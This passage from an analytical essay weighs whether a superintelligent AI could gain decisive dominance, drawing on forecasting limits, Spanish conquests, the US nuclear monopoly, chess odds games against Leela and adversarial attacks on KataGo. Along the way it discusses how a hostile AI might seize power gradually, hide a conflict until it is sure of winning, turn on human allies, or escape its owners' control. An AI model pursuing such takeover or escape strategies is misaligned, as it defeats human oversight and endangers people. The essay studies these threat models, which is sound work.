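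In the formula for her best choice, the weight on expected future conditions falls quickly with distance in time. If α is 3 and her discount factor is 0.95, the penalty for change is so large that she follows only about a tenth of the variation in θ. Even then, her expectations about conditions 10 periods ahead get only about 1/400 of the weight of those about the current period.

This result helps both sides of the dispute. An agent could gain a great deal from slightly better short-range forecasts, which chaos limits much less than long-range ones. But people who can change course easily would lose little by having worse long-range forecasts than an AI, provided they could predict its next few moves. For example, a government that can revoke a system's access to computers within an hour does not need to know what the system will do in a year.

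The model leaves out two things that matter in a struggle for control. Millner and Heyen acknowledge that its decision-maker cannot affect her surroundings, so the model is about adapting rather than controlling. She also never makes a fatal mistake. The American Economic Association contrasts her with farmers, who have to choose their crops at the start of the season and cannot change them if the weather turns out badly. Long forecasts are more useful in such cases. An agent that could gain power in small, reversible steps would be like Millner and Heyen's decision-maker, while one that had to risk everything on a single attempt would be more like a farmer.

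### Ceilings and relative advantage

A limit on prediction removes an agent's advantage only if its rivals are also close to that limit. Nobody can forecast next month's weather much better than a table of past averages, so a superintelligence would have almost no advantage in forecasting it over someone with the table. But the limit for designing medicines or finding flaws in software may be far beyond what people can do, and we can't use chaos theory to work out how far.

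Even when no one can predict well, an agent that predicts slightly better than its rival can gain a decisive advantage. In the market model, the accurate trader could never tell what would happen next, but it knew the odds slightly better than an equally patient rival who never learned, and that was enough to ruin the rival.

According to AI Impacts' summary, Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that extra intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers.

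The Swedish data are weak evidence for this because, as AI Impacts points out, they could equally reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other qualities that leaders need, such as charisma. The data also cover only the human range of ability, so they can't show what happens far above it. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since humans are bad at many things that are predictable in principle. Kaj Sotala reviewed research on human expertise to see how far AI could surpass it. Sotala also found limits to prediction, but thought AI could still improve substantially on people.

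Other impossibility results have similar weaknesses as arguments for limits on AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet for relying on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats brute-force search on random problems. The theorem has little bearing on the problems people face, which are far from random.

### Knowledge that has to come from outside

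Missing data may be a more serious obstacle than chaos for an AI system new to a field, because chaos limits what anyone can know, while the system's rivals may already have the data it lacks.

Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, suggested that the world is like chess, with physics as its rules and vastly more possible moves. A system could then learn by practising in a simulation of the world, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter, replied in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. His main point is that AlphaZero practised the real game, whereas a simulated rocket is only as accurate as its designers' knowledge of real rockets.

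Simulation can work well for simple physical tasks. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand, with some caveats. Harder tasks need a great deal of real data. By 2021 the driverless car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, which Lee puts at about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. When he wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers. They still had trouble following directions from police officers, whom Waymo could not have simulated properly without simulating their brains.

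Some of the missing facts are secret. Lee imagines China's leaders asking an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The plan would depend on where Taiwan's troops were, what weapons its allies had hidden, and whether the American public would support intervention. The AI could not deduce these facts from first principles, and China could not run practice invasions to learn them.

Rocket designers face a different problem, because they may not know what their simulations leave out. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, and a simulator will show this only if its programmers thought to include sloshing. Engineers who already knew about the danger could design around it without the simulator. Lee adds, in the discussion of an earlier essay, that a supplier may send a part that doesn't match its specifications, so the real rocket differs from even a perfect simulation of the design.

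Lee also argues in that discussion that much useful knowledge is scattered through organisations in small pieces, and that workers could not put some of it into words. If a stranger started asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell them to stop answering. Another Understanding AI reader recalled a doctoral student who did not know that the reader's company had already made her thesis irrelevant. A system trained on published text would be in the same position. It could get some of this knowledge by breaking into company databases, but not the part that nobody has written down.

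Lee's critics reply that past experience can replace many new trials. Engineers know enough about steel, concrete and wind to get a new skyscraper design right the first time. An AI system could draw on records of this experience, and it might see connections between fields that no human specialist has time to learn. This is a good reply for mature technologies, but it is less convincing for new weapons or political manoeuvres, where there are few records of earlier attempts.

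A stronger reply is that an agent can gain an advantage over its rivals by needing fewer trials or running them faster, even if it can't avoid trials altogether. Suppose a company spends 50 weeks thinking about a new engine and another 50 running ten five-week tests, one after another. An AI that did the thinking instantly but ran the same tests would finish in 50 weeks, only twice as fast. If it also learned enough from each test to need only four, it would finish in 20 weeks, five times as fast as the company. Running tests at the same time would save more time, as long as the design of one did not depend on the results of another.

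Covid-19 vaccine development shows how much trials can matter. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December. Faster thinking at the design stage could have saved two days at most. Better predictions of which doses were safe and effective might have saved months, but regulators would have needed a reason to trust those predictions.

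King later agreed that a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations, and wrote that he and Lee differed mainly over how much better those simulations would be than human ones. Lee expects people to use narrow AI systems to build better simulators of their own, which would reduce the gap. Neither has measured the gap. It probably varies widely between fields and is smallest where each trial is slow and needs other people's consent. Physical trials also make secrecy harder. An agent developing a rocket has to order parts, hire workers and find somewhere to launch, and somebody may notice or refuse at each step, unless the agent already controls an organisation that does such things routinely.

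## What past conquests and technological leads show

Proponents of the dominance argument often cite cases in which a small or weak group overcame a much larger one. Better knowledge played some part in all of them, but so did allies, disease, industry and luck.

The broadest case is the rise of humans over other apes. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight, yet the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends on what people do with their forests. Nearly all of people's power over chimpanzees comes from the shared knowledge Grace described, which our species built up over 300,000 years. Apes also couldn't learn from what humans were doing, but people could copy an AI system's inventions or switch off its servers. The case is good evidence that a large enough gap in understanding brings control, but not that it does so quickly or against opponents who can learn.

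### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Wars between human societies are a closer comparison, because both sides can learn. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that three such wars make it more plausible that a small AI could take over the world.

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants drove him out with heavy losses. Smallpox then killed people on every side. In May 1521 Cortés attacked again with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and won.

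Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. The emperor Atahualpa had some forty thousand men nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro ambushed him, collected a huge ransom and executed him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppets and put down rebellions until their control was complete in 1572.

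Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, completing his plan by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He suggests the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could imitate Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for generations. An AI with a similar advantage over its rivals would not need godlike technology to dominate them.

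If Kokotajlo is right, the important knowledge was how conquests work in general. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, and learned about it from interpreters and allies as he went. This is some evidence that an agent doesn't need detailed local knowledge before it can act.

Historians give the invaders less credit. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the period and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. Stefan Rinke, in one of those books, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, some of whom found the Spaniards useful. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* similarly presents the conquest as in many respects a civil war, since Indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards beside them,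 according to Publishers Weekly's review. Restall also rejects the idea that the Spaniards won through superior cunning. He attributes the Aztec defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel, according to the Native American news outlet ICT.

In the discussion under Grace's reading-group post, Kokotajlo answers that an AI would have local help too. It might advise one side in a war between humans and somehow be in charge by the end. But joining a winning coalition is easier than ruling it afterwards. The Spaniards came to rule their allies by breaking their treaties with them, as reinforcements arrived from Europe and epidemics weakened those allies. An AI adviser would need some other way to keep its human allies from turning on it.

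The role of disease is also disputed. After readers objected that he had neglected it, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Albuquerque is his best evidence because no plague helped the Portuguese, but Albuquerque captured ports rather than empires. The political scientist Jason Sharman points out that before about 1800 Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease contributed more than military skill, according to StrategyPage's summary of his view. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states.

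In a review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, the historian Kaveh Yazdani says he thinks Sharman goes too far. Yazdani describes how the British East India Company gained control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, through gunfire, strategy, bribery and loans from Indian bankers. Bengal's taxes then gave the Company more revenue than any other power in India, which helped it defeat the southern state of Mysore by the end of the century. This is a better example of compounding than Mexico, because the Company used each gain to pay for the next. Its expansion took about forty years, and its rivals could see it happening.

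### How often small forces won

Several Spanish expeditions failed, which casts doubt on Kokotajlo's further argument that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. Juan Ponce de León sailed to Florida in 1521 and died after a battle with the Calusa. Sickness and hostile neighbours destroyed the settlement that Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded in Georgia in 1526. Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition ended in a shipwreck off Texas in 1528. According to a Macmillan textbook, the Spaniards concluded after a generation of exploring that there was only one Mexico and one Peru. The University of West Florida's *The Settlement of Spanish Florida* covers seven early attempts at settlement, five Spanish and two French, of which only St Augustine survived.

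Some of those who failed had the experience that Kokotajlo credits for the victories. Hernando de Soto had served under Pizarro before he searched the American Southeast for another empire as rich as the Incas', and he died there. Pedro de Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains before he led an expedition in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. He lost many of his followers in the snow of the Andes and found that another Spaniard had got there first.

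One reason for the difference may be that the Southeast had no empire to seize. Cortés and Pizarro each gained a hold over millions of people by capturing one man, but the peoples whom de Soto met had no single ruler, and neither does the modern world.

The conquests show that a small force with better knowledge of some kind can defeat a far larger one. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because writers remember the winners and nobody has a full list of attempts. We also can't isolate the effect of knowledge, since the winners had steel, horses and allies as well. Chess games in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing are a cleaner test, because people can repeat them and count how often that player loses.

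### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that this four-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage. He thought the Americans could have stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb but chose not to. John von Neumann had wanted them to try, and recommended a nuclear strike on Moscow. Christiano doubts that AI will bring a decisive advantage without a sudden jump in capability.

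An American nuclear strike on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s probably would not have worked. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the military balance, gives the number of American warheads as 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack, half the simulated bombs would have landed more than 3 km from their targets, too far for a bomb of the Hiroshima type to destroy them. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American planners feared that it could overrun continental Europe within six months. They expected to need a large ground war as well as nuclear bombing to win.

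Readers of Christiano's post replied that the American arsenal was small partly because the country had stopped preparing for war, and that destroying a few capitals and arms factories might have forced a surrender. This is possible, especially by 1949. But the United States would still have needed a much larger industrial effort, and leaders willing to kill millions of people, to turn its lead into control. An AI might be more willing to do that than President Truman was, but it would still need the industry to produce the bombers.

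The monopoly did have some effect. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off land routes to West Berlin, which it might not have dared to do if the bomb had given the Americans complete dominance. But it left the air routes open, barely interfered with the airlift that supplied the city, and ended the blockade without getting what it wanted. The study attributes this caution partly to fear of a nuclear attack, though it found little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders made decisions during the crisis.

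The American nuclear lead was also hard to keep or even to measure. A Soviet physicist who joined the atomic espionage department after the war found about 10,000 pages of secret reports, mostly American, in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. Hiroshima had also shown every government that a bomb was possible. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how hard the Americans tried to predict when their monopoly would end. The first Soviet test still surprised everyone, including those whose forecasts had been about right.

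Software can be reproduced faster than bombs, which favours the dominance argument. The United States needed years to turn a working design into a large arsenal, mainly because refining uranium and plutonium is slow. A company with a working AI system can immediately make as many copies as its computers can run, though a thief can copy the system just as easily.

### The Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a much shorter lead could be decisive. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

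Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring the same kind of victory, because automated researchers might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a three-year lead would match the coalition's technological lead. A one-year lead would equal only ten years of technology, so for one year to be enough, progress would have to be faster than that, or a smaller gap than the coalition's would have to be decisive.

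The Gulf War is the clearest of these cases of better information winning battles. Coalition tank crews had sights that worked at night and in dust storms, so they could often fire before the Iraqis saw them. But the coalition's technology consisted of thousands of tanks, aircraft and guided weapons, which American industry had spent decades developing and building. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten that process. The coalition also had better-trained troops and the use of Saudi bases, and it had been bombing Iraqi forces for more than five weeks when the ground war began.

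The coalition won the war but did not gain control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The United States overthrew him within weeks in 2003, then fought an insurgency for years. Sharman sees this as part of a pattern in which Western powers win most battles but lose most wars. Yazdani replies that such defeats reflect political decisions more than military capacity, since the United States could have used far more force than it did. A ruthless AI might not hold back, but if it needed people's labour or cooperation, it could not simply destroy them.

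Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent by locating submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors. There is no past war to test this against. The attack would have to succeed almost perfectly, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities.

### Intelligence and authority

The physicists who understood the atomic bomb best did not control it. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed it, and in 1954 the US government revoked his security clearance. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues more generally that intelligence should not be equated with power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, he writes, Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.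 If it means skill at abstract thinking, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together, and training AI systems to write code does not obviously give them either.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and finds this more likely than one AI outthinking the world.

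One weakness of the objection is that it compares humans with one another. Presidents and physicists have similar brains, so small differences in charisma, ambition or luck can decide who gains power. Chimpanzees are much less intelligent than people and can't compete with them for power. If an AI system were as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, we could infer little about its prospects from the weak link between intelligence and power among humans. One reader of Patel's essay suggested that a system might also combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

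The same reader argued that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a goal together without the trust that human organisations depend on. If so, the Trevithick example supports the dominance argument, because a company running a million copies of an inventor would be more like Britain than like Trevithick. The company could be both Patel's automated firm and the large, coordinated agent that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

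Patel's picture still matters in practice, because a firm that grows by selling things has customers, owners and tax bills, and governments have time to notice its growth and respond. If several firms had similar systems, competition might also keep any one firm from dominating. The copies would not need to win one another's trust, but they would run on people's computers, so they would have to keep the owners' consent or find a way to do without it.

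## Games in which skill has to overcome a material handicap

In an odds game of chess, the stronger player starts with pieces missing. The results of these games show roughly how much missing material a given advantage in skill can make up for.

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated A can expect an average score against an opponent rated B of

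1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equally rated players can each expect half a point per game. A player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect about one point in 11 games, and a player rated 800 points below can expect about one in 101. A player's performance rating in an event is the rating at which the formula would have predicted the player's score. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, masters are rated about 2200, international masters about 2400, and grandmasters usually 2500 or more.

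### An amateur against Stockfish

In a 2023 experiment described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess program rated about 3549. With equal material, the Elo formula gives titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning.

Against Stockfish, titotal lost only one game in ten with an extra queen, and won two of the first four with two extra bishops. With an extra knight, titotal lost every game. An extra rook helped much less than the two bishops, although the usual count gives them similar values, five pawns for the rook and six for the bishops. With the rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win. A rook normally stays in its corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

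titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, the human side starts with 39 points of material against 30. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, it has 27 against 18, so its advantage has grown from 30 to 50 per cent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces with which to set traps.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details, because the amateur should simply expect to lose. titotal replied that the same reasoning would make Stockfish unbeatable without its queen, which it isn't. At some point a shortage of resources is too great for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI while it still depended on them for electricity and computers, they might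 have an advantage of that size. A reader objected that a capable AI would not let anyone find out there was a fight until it was sure of winning.

titotal also quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster with long experience of odds games, who thinks an extra piece is worth more to a better player. By his estimate, a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. An advantage in resources therefore protects people only if they know how to use it.

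### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

Stockfish searches for the move that works best against perfect replies, which is sensible between equals. But a side without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it plays, so the search does little to favor a move that would confuse a human over one that only delays defeat.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why exploiting an opponent is risky. A player who picks each shape at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but can't exploit anyone else either. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter of the time each, always playing paper would win half the games and lose only a quarter. But an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every game.

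Since 2024, volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, to play with a material handicap. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as though its opponent were weaker and more likely to make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives a rating of about 1800 for the resulting bot, which starts without its queen, in rapid games on Lichess, a free chess website. titotal's rapid rating there was 1600, so the formula would predict a score of about 24 per cent for titotal against this bot, compared with roughly 90 per cent against Stockfish.

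Contempt was of limited help because Leela's neural network had learned chess from games that started with all the pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network played as if missing bishops were still on the board and neglected the pawns those bishops would have protected.

The volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games, in which Leela usually gave odds to a second network trained to play like a human. A weakened engine might not have worked in place of the human-like network, because *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that a program can match people's overall results without choosing the moves they choose. Since the human-like network always had the extra piece, Leela's new network learned both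 how to play without that piece and how people play when they have it.

Two matches at knight odds suggest how much this helped. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the version that used only contempt, with 6 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, scored 1 win, 6 losses and 7 draws against a specialized network, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match at a slower pace, in which a specialized network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws.

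Leela chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, but it still played odds games worse when it searched for too long. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains why and presents a remedy. Suppose Leela is considering a trap. One reply loses the opponent a rook, worth five pawns, while another wins a pawn from Leela. At first the search might examine the bad reply 60 per cent of the time and the good one 40 per cent. As the search continues, it examines the good reply nearly all the time, so the value of the trap falls towards −1 pawn and Leela rejects it, even though most people would have fallen into it.

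Search contempt stops this by freezing the proportions of the opponent's replies after a small number of looks. In the example, the trap keeps a value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 pawns, however long the search goes on. Leela can spend the extra effort on its own moves without making its imagined opponent any stronger. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search contempt |
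|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The change gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online. The table is also evidence about the second premise, that a better world model yields better plans. With ordinary search, Leela's calculations became more accurate as it searched more, but its model of the opponent became less accurate, and its results eventually got worse. An agent that planned against people as if they never made mistakes would have the same weakness.

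titotal's experiment therefore measured how well a program plays a piece down when nobody has designed it for the task. The numbers are out of date, but the broader claim that a large enough handicap defeats any skill still holds. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes beating Leela after about ten attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights.

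### How much time is worth

In November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the odds bots, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. There was prize money to make them take the games seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

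Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponent made a mistake. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with an engine's, and some people lost with more than 90 per cent. The winners simplified into endgames, as titotal had. With few pieces left, a person can check every threat, and a better search helps much less.

Leela did far better when its opponents had less time. From February 2025 it played 59 rook-odds games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each and two extra seconds per move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. The Leela Chess Zero project infers that strong human players gain about 600 Elo at rook odds from playing at the slower pace instead of blitz, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 in ordinary chess.

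This is probably too high, for three reasons that would each make time look more valuable than it is. First, the players' ratings averaged 2714 in the blitz games and 2166 in Jerusalem, and Leela's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of its opponents. Leela plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50 per cent at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw, which weaker players accept and stronger ones refuse. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417, which would reduce the gap to 492. Second, many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers, who were probably better than their ratings suggested. Third, online results may overstate Leela's strength, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, because people who start winning often move to smaller odds, while those who keep losing carry on.

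Still, other matches support an effect of several hundred points. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then rated 2473, played eight knight-odds games against Leela with an hour each and 30 extra seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to a report by Kaufman quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The next day Fabiano Caruana, ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games at the same odds and lost 8.5 to 0.5. Leela was also searching 50% more positions by then, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

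In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela had no queen and its opponent had no queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says that he first allowed three minutes per player. Leela scored more than 86 per cent over the first 300 games against strong players, so he added one second per move. Leela played more than 400 further games before the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. Xiong had lost on his first day, and he credited earlier practice against the queen-odds bot. The international master Felix Xie had the next best score, 25 to 32. Kaufman then opened a challenge at odds of two knights and expected that only a player about as strong as Xiong would win it.

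Even an extra second per move seems to have mattered. It usually took more than 70 moves to beat Leela, so a winner usually had over a minute on top of the original three minutes. Leela's performance rating was more than 100 points higher without the extra second, though practice may explain part of this, since most people played the slower games later.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves nothing, because people make elementary mistakes at that speed. Kaufman replied that it is hard to get titled players to play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. Whittington's objection is good if the question is how well people can defend a material advantage at their best. But the dominance argument's third premise is about whether rivals can respond in time, so it matters that a queen protects a grandmaster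 with an hour much better than one with three minutes. People would therefore have reason to build in delays, since a hostile AI would have reason to force them into quick decisions.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, in 97 per cent of games, but lost to human amateurs.

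Wang and colleagues trained the attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early while behind on points, which worked when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the stones.

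This training took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but people could copy the attacker's strategy without using a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

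KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two further defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. New versions of the ring attack beat all of them:

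| Program and defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more examples | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
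| KataGo, May 2024, trained on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks harder, and each worked well against the attacks it was designed for. For example, after the first round of extra training, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But the researchers could always train another attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from self-play, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges. The newest KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not show how vulnerable the program is in late 2026.

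The Go attackers and the Leela bots win in much the same way, by predicting the mistakes of a particular opponent. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, another Leela developer, Kolby McGowan, suggested using the search method from the KataGo attack to improve the odds bots. Leela is stronger than the players it exploits, whereas the Go attackers are weaker than KataGo. An agent with a much better model of the game than its rivals can therefore still lose to them if they model the agent well enough to predict its mistakes.

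Whether people could do this to a hostile AI depends on their access to it. Wang and colleagues could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked and lose thousands of practice games to an opponent that never changed. A company has the same access to its own systems, so it could look for such weaknesses in advance. Finding them in an AI that had escaped and was still learning would be much harder. The AI might also find weaknesses in individual people. Leela models human players in general, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a bot could predict one person's mistakes by studying their past games.

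### What chess and Go leave out

The results show that a better model of the opponent can make up for a large material disadvantage, but makes up for less when the weaker player has time to think. They can show this because the rules fix so much else. Both players see the whole board, neither can add pieces, and each has to wait for the other to move. Games also reward mainly one kind of thinking, as Patel has warned.

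A real conflict would have no fixed rules. An AI could invent a weapon, and people could cut off its power. The AI could also act many times while people were deciding what to do, whereas Leela's speed helps it only because its opponents' time is limited. Both sides would also have incomplete information. The AI might not know what defences people had, and people might not know that a contest had begun.

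The players in these matches also had to play without help. Kaufman would not pay anyone he suspected of using a chess engine, because a player with an extra rook and an ordinary engine would almost never lose. Governments or companies facing a hostile AI would have no such restriction and could use other AI systems. titotal suggests that a weaker system under human control might beat a stronger one that has fewer resources. That depends on the weaker system remaining under human control.

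Leela's developers also used a huge number of recorded human games to train networks that make human mistakes. An AI that talks with millions of people could collect similar data about persuasion, but nobody has comparable data on attempts to seize power.

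## How well present systems predict, and what it gains them

Attempts to seize power are too rare to provide much data, but elections and changes in oil prices and interest rates happen often enough to provide more. There are now records of how well AI systems forecast them and of what some of those forecasts have earned.

### Forecasting against people

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on Monday and a 30 per cent chance on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. Her score is

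((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

Lower scores are better. Somebody who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, and somebody who was always certain and always wrong would score 1.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half from public data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and similar sites, and many are about single events. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36 per cent. Forecasters receive the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

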